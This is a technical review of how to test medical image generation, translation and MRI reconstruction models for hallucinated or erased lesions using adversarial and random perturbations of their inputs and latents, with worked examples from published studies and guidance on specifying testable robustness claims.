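# Adversarial latent-space testing of medical image synthesis and editing systems

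## How medical image generators work and how they fail without warning

Adversarial latent-space testing is a way to look for dangerous errors in software that produces medical images. This software computes images that no scanner recorded, such as a CT-like picture made from an MRI, a chest X-ray with one finding altered, or a brain scan of a patient who never existed. Many of these programs first compress their input into a much smaller set of numbers, called the latent, and build the image from that. A tester can change the latent slightly and check whether a lesion disappears from the image, or a new one appears, while the rest still looks like a good scan.

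Direct evidence from medical tools is limited. Much of the research is on models for ordinary photographs, and much of the medical research is on the related problem of reconstructing MRI scans, where researchers perturbed the input, not the latent.

### From scan to latent and back

Suppose a hospital feeds an MRI slice of 512 by 512 pixels into a medical image generator. A neural network called the encoder compresses the slice's 262,144 brightness values into a smaller set of numbers called the latent. A common design divides each side by eight and keeps four numbers per position, so the latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, a sixteenth as many as the original. Another network, the decoder, turns the latent back into an image. Developers train the two networks together so that the output resembles the input.

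This compression can lose small features. At half a millimetre per pixel, a 3 mm brain lesion is six pixels across, smaller than the eight-pixel square that each position in the latent represents. The encoder also uses the surrounding pixels, so the lesion affects a somewhat wider area of the latent, but the information about it can still be held in a few dozen numbers among thousands. If those numbers change, the decoder may well produce a convincing image of a brain without the lesion.

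*Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 232 papers, describes the best-known version of this design, the variational autoencoder. Its encoder produces a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in the latent, then draws the latent as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The same scan can therefore give slightly different latents on different runs. The images tend to be blurry because the model averages over many possible outputs.

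A diffusion model gets sharper results by a different method. In training, developers add noise to an image in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. According to *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (Safari, Eidex and colleagues, 2025), the network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and estimates the added noise $\epsilon_0$, and training minimises $\|\epsilon_0 - \hat\epsilon(x_t, t)\|^2$. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A latent diffusion model does all of this on the latent, which takes less computation, and decodes only at the end. A text instruction or another scan can guide the denoising. The model fills in whatever the guidance doesn't specify from what it learned about its training images.

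### Four uses, and what counts as correct in each

*Generation from scratch* starts from noise, sometimes with a label such as "pneumonia". The image doesn't depict a real patient, so it is correct if the anatomy is possible and the requested disease is present. A large batch should also be roughly as varied as a real population. Pang and colleagues found that developers mainly use such images to fill gaps in training data, so an error reaches patients indirectly, through a diagnostic model that learned from false examples.

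*Image translation* produces an image of one type from an image of another. The correct output is the image that the other scanner would have made of the same patient at the same time. If the patient had both scans, a tester can compare the generated image with the real one.

*Image editing* changes a chosen feature and should leave everything else as it was. If a user asks an editor to remove fluid from around a lung, the ribs, the heart and any small nodule nearby should not change. The tester can check those parts against the original scan, but usually has no reference for the altered part, since nobody scanned this patient without the fluid.

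*Reconstruction* computes an image from a scanner's raw measurements, so it is not synthesis, but it is prone to similar failures. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write the measurements as $y = Ax + n$, where $x$ is the true image, $A$ describes what the scanner records and $n$ is noise. To shorten the scan, operators skip some of the measurements, and then many different images fit the same data. A classical method picks one by minimising

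$$\|Ax - y\|_2^2 + \lambda R(x).$$

The left-hand term penalises disagreement with the measurements (data consistency), and $R$ penalises images that look implausible. A correct output shows what a full-length scan would have shown. Data consistency only partly ensures that the image matches the patient, because if some pattern $h$ satisfies $Ah = 0$, then $x$ and $x + h$ fit the measurements equally well. Part of a lesion can lie in $h$, and whether that part appears in the image then depends on $R$, or on the neural network that modern methods use instead.

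### Hallucination and silent failure

A hallucination is a realistic feature in the output that the patient does not have, or the absence of one the patient does have. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for invented features and calls a missed lesion an "illusion". The broader definition suits testing better because removing a real tumour from the image is at least as bad for the patient as adding a false one.

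A silent failure is a clinically harmful output error that the tool, its automatic checks and the intended reader all fail to flag. Many hallucinations are not silent failures. A false vessel in a region that no one needs to assess does no harm, and a radiologist may spot a false mass at once. Silent failures can also occur without hallucinations. A synthetic CT that is uniformly a little too bright contains no false feature, but a radiotherapy planner who trusts its values could calculate the wrong dose.

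Hallucinations can arise without any attack on the model, in a way that has been understood since at least 2018. Many translation tools are trained adversarially, as in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A translator network $f$ produces images, and a discriminator network $D$ estimates whether an image is a real member of the target type. The translator learns to minimise $\mathbb{E}[-\log D(f(a))]$ over source images $a$, which rewards outputs that look real to the discriminator but does not compare them with the correct image of the same patient.

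Suppose half of the source scans show a tumour, but 80% of the target scans that developers happened to collect do. A translator that matches the target population exactly has to add a tumour to at least 30 of every 100 images. If none of the target scans show a tumour, it has to erase every tumour in the source scans.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) deliberately created this situation in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They translated one type of brain MRI (FLAIR) into another (T1), using simulated scans for which they had both versions. Of 1,700 slices, half with tumours, they used 1,400 to build training sets and held back 300. They trained models with three objectives. CycleGAN learns from unpaired scans and adds a check that translating an image to the other type and back returns the original. A conditional GAN learns from matched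 pairs, and its discriminator also receives the source image. The simplest model has no discriminator and only minimises the pixel-by-pixel difference from the true T1 image (an L1 loss). For each objective, they varied the share of tumour images in the target set across eleven values from 0% to 100%, which gave 33 models.

CycleGAN changed the diagnosis most. A classifier found tumours in a larger share of its translated test images as the share of tumours in its target set rose, although the test patients were the same. The there-and-back check did not prevent this; Cohen and colleagues point out that a translator can encode in its output the information needed for the return translation and still show the wrong anatomy. The conditional GAN gave steadier diagnoses, but its pixel error varied with the training mix. The L1 model did best, failing badly only when it was trained without tumours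 and then tested on images that contained them.

The experiment has limits. The classifier that stood in for a doctor was right only 80% of the time, the scans were simulated, and nobody would knowingly train on a target set with 0% or 100% tumours (Cohen and colleagues themselves call their opening illustration a caricature). But a classifier with a constant error rate would blur the results equally at all eleven steps, so it would not make them climb. In some slices that the classifier labelled correctly for all 33 models, the tumour still shrank at the low end of the range and grew at the high end, so a test that only checks whether a tumour is present would pass those images.

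It is less certain how far this applies to latent diffusion models, because Cohen and colleagues tested older designs. But the underlying cause remains, as Safari and colleagues still trace hallucinations to objectives that match a distribution and to small or biased training sets, and diffusion models also learn the distribution of their training images. It seems reasonable to expect their outputs to shift towards the typical patient too, wherever the input does not fully determine the output.

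### High scores on wrong images

Reconstruction methods can be tested on real patients' scans. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which eight groups reconstructed brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements. The organisers had the full measurements, so they could compute the true image and compare each entry with it. They ranked the entries by SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows of two images and averages the results (1 means identical). Six radiologists then judged how well the three top-ranked entries in each track showed the disease, using the true image as reference.

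Several of these finalists' images contained hallucinations. One entry at fourfold acceleration showed a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. One at eightfold acceleration showed a bright line that looked like a cleft of cerebrospinal fluid, and also blurred the edge of a tumour. Another showed either a false sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or an exaggerated vessel. In some cases a model turned an abnormality into what looked like normal anatomy, which is more worrying than the reverse. These errors all occurred on ordinary, unperturbed scans.

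The SSIM scores of these images were high, which is unsurprising because a small false structure affects few of the windows over which SSIM is averaged. A false vessel 2 pixels wide and 20 long touches about 200 of the roughly 100,000 windows (7 by 7 pixels each) in a 320 by 320 image. Even if the score in all of them fell to zero, the average would drop by 0.002. For comparison, the top four entries at fourfold acceleration scored between 0.955 and 0.965.

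In 16 of 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best rating. A metric can therefore rank methods sensibly and still miss an invented structure that would mislead a surgeon, and Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic method at the time that would have detected one. It is unclear whether these were silent failures in the strict sense, because the radiologists had the true image to compare with. A clinic would have no such image, and the competition did not measure how many of the false structures the radiologists would have caught without it.

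### What is in clinical use in 2026

Several translation tools have reached the market, many of them for radiotherapy. Treatment planners need a CT because its values show how strongly each tissue absorbs radiation, and software that computes one from an MRI can spare the patient a scan. The FDA cleared MRI Planner, made by the Swedish company Spectronic Medical, in August 2022. Its entry in the US government's device database (AccessGUDID, *DEVICE*) lists it as in commercial distribution and describes a synthetic CT that can replace the conventional one in planning. MRI Planner also has the European CE mark, according to AuntMinnie's *GE HealthCare expands radiation oncology portfolio*. Hall (2022), in *Philips Gets FDA Nod for MRI Head and Neck Radiotherapy Application*, reported clearance for a Philips product that lets MRI serve as the only planning scan. Innolitics (2026), which republishes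 FDA records, lists Varian planning software that generates a synthetic CT from MRI.

In radiotherapy the synthetic image mostly feeds a calculation, but a radiologist reads SubtleSYNTH's output directly. Innolitics' *SubtleSYNTH (1.x)* describes how the program uses two ordinary types of spine MRI to compute a third, STIR, which suppresses the signal from fat. A company news release, Applied Radiology's *Subtle Medical’s AI-Powered Synthetic Imaging Software Gets FDA Clearance* (2024), announced the clearance in July of that year. Cohen and colleagues had advised against this kind of direct interpretation of translated images until there were proper tools to verify the translation. However, Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Clears AI Software for Creating Synthetic MRI STIR Images* cites a 2023 multicentre study that found the synthetic images "diagnostically interchangeable" with acquired ones.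 This is a good result for typical cases, but it does not rule out a rare hallucination.

Image enhancement, which is closely related to reconstruction, is probably more widespread. Subtle Medical's enhancement software for MRI and PET is installed on more than 1,300 scanners, according to AuntMinnie's *Subtle Medical wins FDA clearance for CT image enhancement software*. Another cleared product, AiMIFY, comes close to editing. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears AI software from Bracco Subtle Medical* reports that it amplifies the effect of contrast agent in a brain MRI up to two times. It should leave everything else in the image unchanged.

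None of these clearances covers a program that edits a scan from a written instruction or generates patients from scratch. Published work on both is mainly research, though a regulator may have approved such a program outside these few clearances. The benefits of PET images computed from CT or MRI are also largely untested in robust clinical trials, according to Xia and colleagues.

This type of FDA clearance means the agency found a product substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the evidence behind it can be modest. FDA (2025) cleared ARTAssistant, which computes a synthetic CT from an MRI or from the lower-quality cone-beam CT that a treatment machine takes. Its maker, Manteia, trained the conversion model on 560 image sets from China and tested it on 247 from the United States. Manteia compared radiation doses calculated on real and synthetic CTs and checked that organ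 outlines matched, but ran no clinical trial. These are sensible tests of ordinary accuracy, but they could easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one scan in 500 and the 247 sets were independent draws, the chance that none would show it is $0.998^{247}$, or about 61%.

### Adversarial perturbation

A tester can search for a rare fault instead of waiting for it to turn up in a sample. An adversarial perturbation is a small change found by optimisation to cause the largest error, or a chosen one. As a toy example, suppose a tool draws a lesion whenever a weighted sum of 65,536 pixel values passes some threshold, with every weight either +1 or −1. If each pixel moves up or down by one grey level at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 256. If each pixel instead moves in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by 65,536. A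 reader would hardly see either change, but the second shifts the sum about 256 times as far. Real networks are not simple sums, but a tester with access to the network can still compute how the output responds to each input number and use this in much the same way, on the pixels or on the latent. Muckley and colleagues pointed to earlier studies that had shown neural networks to be unstable in this way, and remarked that some of the perturbations lacked realism. This is a fair objection, because a disturbance that no scanner, patient or encoder would ever produce may reveal very little about the next patient. The tester therefore has to specify which changes are allowed before the search begins.

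## Turning a claim of robustness into something testable

Suppose a company says its MRI translation tool is robust, but a tester adds noise to a scan and a lesion vanishes from the output. The company can reply that it never meant noise that strong, or that scanner, or lesions that small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial inputs, points out that unless such a claim states its conditions, either no experiment can contradict it or almost any experiment can.

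Many medical models come with little evidence of robustness. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined over 50 large models that developers adapt to many medical tasks. They found no robustness tests for 31.4% of the models. For another 33.3%, developers had shown similar performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence because how those datasets relate to one another is usually unknown.

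### The five parts of a testable claim

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The target $T$ is robust if

$$d(T, T_m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D,$$

where $T_m$ is the target after someone sets the modifier to $m$, $D$ is the range of changes the claim covers, $d$ is a distance and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. For a medical image generator, $T$ could be the lesions visible in the output and $m$ a perturbed latent. The tolerance limits how far one patient's image may change, so a clinical claim also has to say for how many patients the limit may fail. That gives five parts: the exact system and version, the patients and scanners, the permitted perturbations, the failure criterion and the tolerated failure rate.

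Take the claim "our model produces robust synthetic FLAIR images", about an invented latent diffusion tool that computes a FLAIR brain image from a patient's T1 and T2 scans. In full it could read:

> This claim applies to version 2.1 of the tool, run with standard preprocessing, 50 denoising steps and a fixed random seed, and to adults with multiple sclerosis scanned at a hospital at 3 tesla on scanner model A or B. For at least 99% of these patients, no change to the latent of length *r* or less makes the tool remove a lesion of 3 mm or more that appears on the patient's real FLAIR scan, or add one that does not appear there. Two radiologists who don't know which images the tester perturbed decide whether a lesion is present. The length *r* is the 95th percentile of the distances between latents from repeat scans of the same patient in one session.

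The system description includes the number of denoising steps because the same weights can give a different image with 20 steps than with 50. The claim doesn't cover children, brain tumours or 1.5 tesla scanners, so a failure in those cases would not contradict it, though it might be a good reason not to use the tool for them. The 1% is a placeholder, since the acceptable rate depends on the clinical use.

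In a report, "the failure rate" could mean the share of random latent changes that remove a lesion, or the share of patients for whom at least one permitted change does. Suppose that for every patient, one in every 1,000 random latent changes of length *r* removes a lesion. A test with random changes then finds a failure rate of 0.1%, but the claim above is false for 100% of patients.

A search for the worst change can also miss it. Carlini and colleagues note that computing the exact worst case is usually intractable, so the share of patients for whom a search finds a failure is a lower bound on the true share. The test report should therefore include the search method and the tester's level of access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a good short example of a testable claim from image classification: 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than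 0.031 and the attacker has full access to the model.

For medicine, Xian and colleagues similarly propose a list of priority scenarios for each task. Their example for a program that drafts MRI reports includes scans from the top four scanner vendors, differences in contrast and resolution, and common imaging artefacts. The list covers the patients-and-scanners part and the perturbations fairly well, but it sets no failure criterion or rate. A developer would have to add both before a program could fail the test.

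### Where the perturbation enters

A tester can perturb the data at several points between the scanner and the finished image. Perturbing it earlier tests more of the system but makes it harder to tell which component failed.

| Entry point | Access the tester needs | Real event it could stand for | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | Raw scanner files and the reconstruction software | Thermal noise, movement, a different sampling pattern | The scanner hardware |
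| Input image | Permission to submit altered image files | Leftover noise, a slightly different position, tampering | The scanner and reconstruction software |
| Latent | A way to stop the program after the encoder and replace the latent | Small differences between repeat scans, if the encoder passes them on | The encoder and everything before it |
| Starting noise of a diffusion model | Control of the random seed or of the noise itself | Running the tool again on the same scan | The encoder, and the response to a changed scan |
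| Text embedding | A way to replace the numbers that the text encoder computes from the instruction | A typing error or a rewording | The text encoder, and any image encoder |

Beyond this minimum access, an efficient search for the worst change needs either the model's weights or a great many queries. A hospital that buys a closed product can usually only submit images, so direct latent perturbation will mostly require the maker's cooperation.

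Each real event in the table is a hypothesis that the tester should check. A change to the latent represents a repeat scan only if some real scan would produce the changed latent, and many latents may not correspond to any real scan. Changes to the starting noise are easier to relate to real use because many diffusion tools draw new noise on every run, so a tester who tries 1,000 random seeds sees what 1,000 users might see. This no longer holds if the tester optimises the noise, because the result may be a pattern that the random generator would practically never draw.

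Perturbations of text embeddings can be only loosely related to the input errors they are meant to represent. In *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation*, Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025) studied Stable Diffusion, a family of general-purpose image models. When they misspelled "dog in black" as "dg in blak", the model drew a person. To study such errors, they perturbed the embedding after the text encoder, which let them separate the encoder's weaknesses from the denoiser's. In one demonstration, they multiplied the embeddings of 10% of the words and word fragments by random noise with a standard deviation of 100, and the picture lost its coherence. A typing error seems very unlikely to have a similar effect on an embedding. A tester could check by passing real misspellings through the text encoder and measuring how far the embedding moves.

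Robustness at one entry point also need not carry over to another. In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) tested five classifiers on each of three sets of non-medical images. They separately perturbed the pixels and the latent of a generator that produced the classifier's input. Resistance to pixel changes did not predict resistance to latent changes, and the classifiers that resisted latent changes tended to be those with high accuracy on clean images. The study tested classifiers, not image generators, but the result is a reason not to accept a pixel-level test as support for a claim of robustness to latent changes.

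### Three purposes, three budgets

The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital that wants to know how often a tool will err under ordinary variation needs perturbations that occur as often in the test as they do in the clinic. Its budget is a probability distribution from which the tester samples at random. This approach can easily miss a rare fault, as could Manteia's test of its synthetic CT software on 247 image sets.

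A developer who wants to find weak points before release should search for the worst change instead. Here the budget limits how large the change can be. It can reasonably be set at the edge of what is plausible or slightly beyond, because a failure just outside the ordinary range still shows the developer which part of the model to fix. The result does not indicate how often the failure will happen.

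A test of defence against a deliberate attacker should base its perturbation budget on what the attacker could change without anyone noticing, whether or not the change looks like scanner noise. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's knowledge, goal and timing, and a security claim should state all three. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because methods rarely stay secret. An intruder in a hospital network can alter an image file more easily than a latent inside a running program, so a security test should normally start from the file, while direct latent perturbation is best suited to finding weak points.

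### Measuring the size of a change

The most common measure is the Euclidean (L2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every number. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single number. Neither depends on anatomy. Brightening a patch of 100 by 100 pixels by one grey level has a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 1^2} = 100$. Darkening a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels by 20 grey levels has the same length, $\sqrt{25 \times 20^2} = 100$. Nobody would notice the first change, but the second could erase a faint lesion. The L∞ distances do differ (1 and 20), but an L∞ limit of 20 would let the search change every pixel in the image by 20 levels.

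Latents have the same problem. In a latent of 16,384 numbers, changing every number by 0.0625 gives a change of length 8, and so does changing only 16 numbers by 2. Those 16 numbers could be at the four positions that hold most of the information about a small lesion. A tester can also limit the change at any one position, which forces the search to spread the change across more positions. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of that number across ordinary scans also helps, because a shift of 0.5 is large for a number that rarely leaves the range from −0.2 to 0.2 but trivial for one that varies between −10 and 10.

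Researchers disagree about how useful distance-based tests are. Carlini and colleagues call them highly limited, but think a model that fails them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Xian and colleagues object that the resulting examples aren't guaranteed to resemble reality. Carlini and colleagues' argument seems sound for attackers, who can choose the worst direction. Xian and colleagues' objection is stronger for ordinary variation such as scanner noise, which isn't aimed in the worst direction.

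### Setting the budget from data

Repeat scans of the same patient are the most direct source for the budget. The tester encodes both scans, measures the distance between the two latents, repeats this for many patients, and uses a high percentile of the distances as the budget. With a variational encoder, the tester should compare the means $\mu$, which leave out the encoder's random noise.

A developer could practise this procedure on public data. In *M4Raw*, Lyu, Mei and colleagues (2023) published raw brain MRI measurements with repeated acquisitions from a 0.3 tesla scanner. *Denoising very low-field magnetic resonance images using native noise modeling* reports that the dataset covers 183 healthy volunteers, and *WCCAN*, which used the data to test an image-sharpening method, lists three repetitions for T1, three for T2 and two for FLAIR. These scans could not be used to set the budget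 for the FLAIR claim above, because that claim concerns patients with multiple sclerosis scanned at ten times the field strength.

The interval between the scans also matters. Repeat scans within a session capture noise and small movements, but not repositioning on another day. Scans taken months apart capture more, but the disease may have changed in between. A budget that includes real new lesions permits perturbations that *should* change the tool's output.

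Measured scanner noise is the second source. Where an image shows only air, any signal is noise, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is easy to compute. Across $n$ values, this noise has a typical Euclidean length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. To turn this into a latent budget, the tester adds simulated noise to many copies of a scan, encodes each copy and records how far the latent moves. The resulting budget depends heavily on the scanner. *Denoising very low-field magnetic resonance images using native noise modeling* reports that the average signal in M4Raw's single-channel images is only about seven times the noise. A budget that suits those images would be far too large for a less noisy scanner.

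An adversarial perturbation matched in length to scanner noise can fairly be described as "no larger than scanner noise", but not as something that "could arise from scanner noise". As in the toy example of the weighted sum, random noise mostly cancels along any one direction, so it would essentially never line up the way an adversarial perturbation of the same length does.

A third method learns the permitted changes from examples. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a variational autoencoder on pairs of small photographs, one with a corruption such as blur or fog and one without. Its latent describes the difference between the two pictures. They measured where real pairs fell in this latent space and set three budgets at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, with radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2. Under a worst-case search within these budgets,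 a classifier trained to resist the changes kept 72.1%, 66.1% and 55.6% accuracy, and an ordinary classifier kept 20.1%, 17.8% and 10.1%. A robustness claim has to state the percentile, because the same classifier can look much more or less robust depending on which one is used.

Wong and Kolter also check whether the budget is large enough. For a real pair of photographs, they look for the permitted change that brings the first closest to the second. If the best match is poor, the budget excludes changes that really happen. A medical tester could run the same check on pairs of scans from two scanners.

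### A physically motivated test on knee MRI

Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) based the perturbations in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* on the physics of scanning and applied them to the raw measurements. The systems they tested reconstruct images rather than synthesise them. They compared two networks on knee scans from the public fastMRI dataset at four- and eightfold acceleration. The UNet cleans up a rough image in one pass, while the E2E-VarNet works in repeated steps and enforces agreement with the measurements at each one.

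The first perturbation was noise. For the measurements $k$ from all the scanner's receiver coils, they searched for the noise $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \| S \odot [f(\mathcal{M}(k+\delta)) - X] \|_2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \eta \|k_i\|_2 \text{ for every coil } i,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ discards the measurements that a faster scan would skip, $f$ is the network and $X$ is the image from the full measurements. The mask $S$ restricts the damage to a chosen region, here the boxes in which annotators had marked disease. The search took ten gradient steps. The budget $\eta$ ran from 0 to 2.5%, and Morshuis and colleagues confirmed that this was similar in scale to the real noise in the background of the images.

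The second perturbation was a rotation of up to 5° in either direction, in steps of 0.1°, as if the patient had lain at a slightly different angle. At each step, the researchers rotated the scan, reconstructed it, rotated the result back and compared it with the original.

As the noise grew, both networks lost quality at about the same rate, which was surprising because the E2E-VarNet's repeated checks against the measurements should have helped. A senior radiologist looked at examples. In one knee with a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, 2% noise at eightfold acceleration made the UNet's image look like an acute injury and the E2E-VarNet's like an old tear. The same noise barely changed the image reconstructed from the full measurements. In another knee, noise aimed at the marked region made a ruptured ligament look more uniform, so a reader might miss the rupture. Noise aimed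 at the whole image had much less effect there. This difference probably explains why an earlier group, which attacked whole images, concluded that the diagnostically relevant regions were largely safe.

Rotations did less damage on average, but they are better evidence about the clinic because patients do lie at slightly different angles. Morshuis and colleagues suggest that similar noise could occur in practice, but they matched only the magnitude of real noise, which is very unlikely to point in the direction that the search found. A rotation varies only in its angle, so their grid of 101 angles covers nearly everything permitted. In the example they examined closely, a UNet reconstruction in which a ligament turned fuzzy at −4.9°, scores were substantially lower across a range of angles.

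Judged as a five-part claim, the study specifies the system, the scans and the perturbations precisely, but its failure criterion is weaker. It uses SSIM for the whole test set and a radiologist's opinion only for selected cases, so it gives no rate of misdiagnosis. Morshuis and colleagues also had to shrink both networks to fit their hardware, and they left open whether the full-size versions behave the same way.

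Later researchers filled some of these gaps. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, used pretrained versions of the two networks and added brain scans. They drew a short white line on the normal reconstruction and searched for a perturbation that would make the network produce the line and leave the rest unchanged. The search needs no image from full measurements, so a tester can run it on any scan with raw data. For the E2E-VarNet on brain scans, the reconstructions with and without the perturbation had an average SSIM of 0.98, and Buğday and colleagues conclude that standard image metrics cannot reliably detect such hallucinations. For the UNet on brain scans, the average was 0.68, which suggests that the perturbations damaged much more than the area of a short line. Their limit on the perturbation,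 an L∞ distance of $10^{-6}$, is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the raw values are.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, extended the test to a diffusion model, using 108 brain scans. They found the worst noise for a different network and applied it to the diffusion model, which then distorted the grey matter even though the noise was limited to 1% of the measurements' length. A tester without access to a product's weights could do the same with a substitute model. Passing would be weak evidence of robustness, because a search against the product itself might still find worse noise.

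Another realistic perturbation is a change in how many measurements the scanner takes. *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification* (2023) treats this as a separate source of instability. Its example is a network trained at fourfold acceleration that receives twofold data, which contain more information than the training data did. None of these studies shows that neural networks are more fragile than the classical methods they replace. Heckel and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that neural networks are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations, and classical methods are also sensitive to them.

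## A first test: adding random noise to the latent

A simple way to test a latent is to add random noise to it and see how much the image changes. Tomczak, Gupta and colleagues (2022) did this in *What can we learn about a generated image corrupting its latent representation?*, using networks that translate abdominal CT into MRI and back. They reasoned that a good latent should tolerate some noise, so an output that changes a lot deserves less trust. The method requires access to the latent but no retraining or reference image.

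### The procedure

For a scan $x$, write the latent as $h = E(x)$ and the ordinary, clean output as $\hat{x} = D(h)$, where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The latent consists of several channels, each a small grid of numbers. For each channel $c$, the tester computes the variance $\sigma_c^2$ of its numbers and draws $k$ sets of random noise:

$$\eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha\sigma_c^2), \quad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

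A channel whose numbers vary widely therefore gets more noise than one whose numbers barely move. A mask $m$ sets the noise to zero wherever the clean output shows only black background. The tester then adds the noise and decodes each damaged latent:

$$\hat{h}_i = h + m \odot \eta_i, \qquad \hat{x}_i = D(\hat{h}_i).$$

Tomczak and colleagues scored each image, rather than the tool as a whole, using $k = 10$ noisy versions made with a noise factor of $\alpha = 3$. Read literally, their formula gives the noise three times the variance of the channel itself, but their wording could also mean that the factor multiplies the standard deviation, which would make the variance nine times as large. A budget based on repeat scans would presumably be far smaller, so a lesion that vanishes at this setting doesn't refute a robustness claim of the kind set out above.

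The first of two scores is the variance of the ten versions at each pixel, $\gamma = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_k)$. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 in five versions and 0.2 in the other five, its variance is 0.04. If all ten versions agree, the variance is zero. A map of $\gamma$ shows where the image is unstable, and the average of $\gamma$ over the image serves as an uncertainty score.

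The second is a confidence score $\delta$, the average mutual information between the clean output and the noisy versions:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{MI}(\hat{x}, \hat{x}_i), \qquad \mathrm{MI}(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of pixels with brightness $x$ in one image and $y$ in the other. The tester estimates it by sorting brightness into $\lfloor\sqrt{n/5}\rfloor$ bins, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the image. A 256 by 256 image gets 114 bins. Mutual information is zero if a pixel's brightness in one image gives no clue to its brightness in the other. Its maximum depends on how varied the clean image is, so a threshold that suits synthetic CTs may not suit synthetic MRIs. The score also covers the whole image, and a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels is only 0.04% of it.

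### A missing patch and a missing tumour

The system under test was TarGAN, a GAN with an extra training objective that preserves the shape of the liver. Tomczak and colleagues used CT, T1 and T2 scans from CHAOS, a public dataset of healthy abdomens, with 20 patients per scan type. They trained TarGAN on half of the data, which left about ten patients per scan type for testing.

They first blacked out a random 50-by-50-pixel square in the input, about 4% of the image. TarGAN filled the hole with plausible healthy tissue, so a reader who saw only the output would have had little reason to doubt it. The confidence score fell in all six translation directions, for example from 2.77 to 2.11 for T1 to CT and from 2.03 to 1.82 for T1 to T2, and the variance maps highlighted the invented region. Average variance was a weaker signal, since it more than doubled for T2 to T1 but rose only from 0.0179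 to 0.0185 for T1 to CT.

The score detected a hallucination that looked fine, which is encouraging, but a simple check of the input would also have found the black square. Tumours are a harder case. Tomczak and colleagues ran the same network on LiTS, a public set of CT scans with liver tumours, and expected high uncertainty because the network had trained only on healthy patients. They saw it only in translation from CT to T1, and only for small tumours, which TarGAN had left out of its output. They concluded that the network had preserved larger tumours in that translation, and tumours of any size in translation from CT to T2, with low uncertainty.

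It is hard to tell from this how many failures the score would miss. Uncertainty did rise where the tool had erased the small lesions, which counts in the score's favour. But the evidence is a handful of example slices, with no count of how many erased lesions raised the score and how many did not. LiTS also contains no MRI of these patients, so nobody could check whether the preserved tumours had the right size and brightness. Uncertainty would be low whether the tool rendered a tumour correctly or made the same error each time.

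An erased lesion can only raise the variance if the latent still holds some trace of it. If the encoder has dropped the lesion altogether, all ten versions may well show the same healthy tissue. This probably happens in practice. Rassmann, Kügler and colleagues (2025), in *Regression is all you need for medical image translation*, compared several ways to compute a FLAIR brain image from T1 and T2. A latent diffusion model could not reproduce the smaller lesions, which they attribute to its compressed latent. When a separate program outlined lesions in its images, the overlap with manual outlines was 32%, against 59% on real FLAIR scans. (They had halved the size of this model's autoencoder to fit their hardware, so the full version might do better.)

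### Does confidence predict a usable image?

Tomczak and colleagues also tested whether the confidence score predicts how well another program can use the image. They trained networks to outline the liver in each type of scan and applied them to TarGAN's outputs. They measured the accuracy of the outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. They then computed the correlation between the Dice and confidence scores.

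| Translation | Mean liver Dice | Correlation with confidence (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| T1 to CT | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| CT to T1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| CT to T2 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| T2 to T1 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| T2 to CT | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| T1 to T2 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

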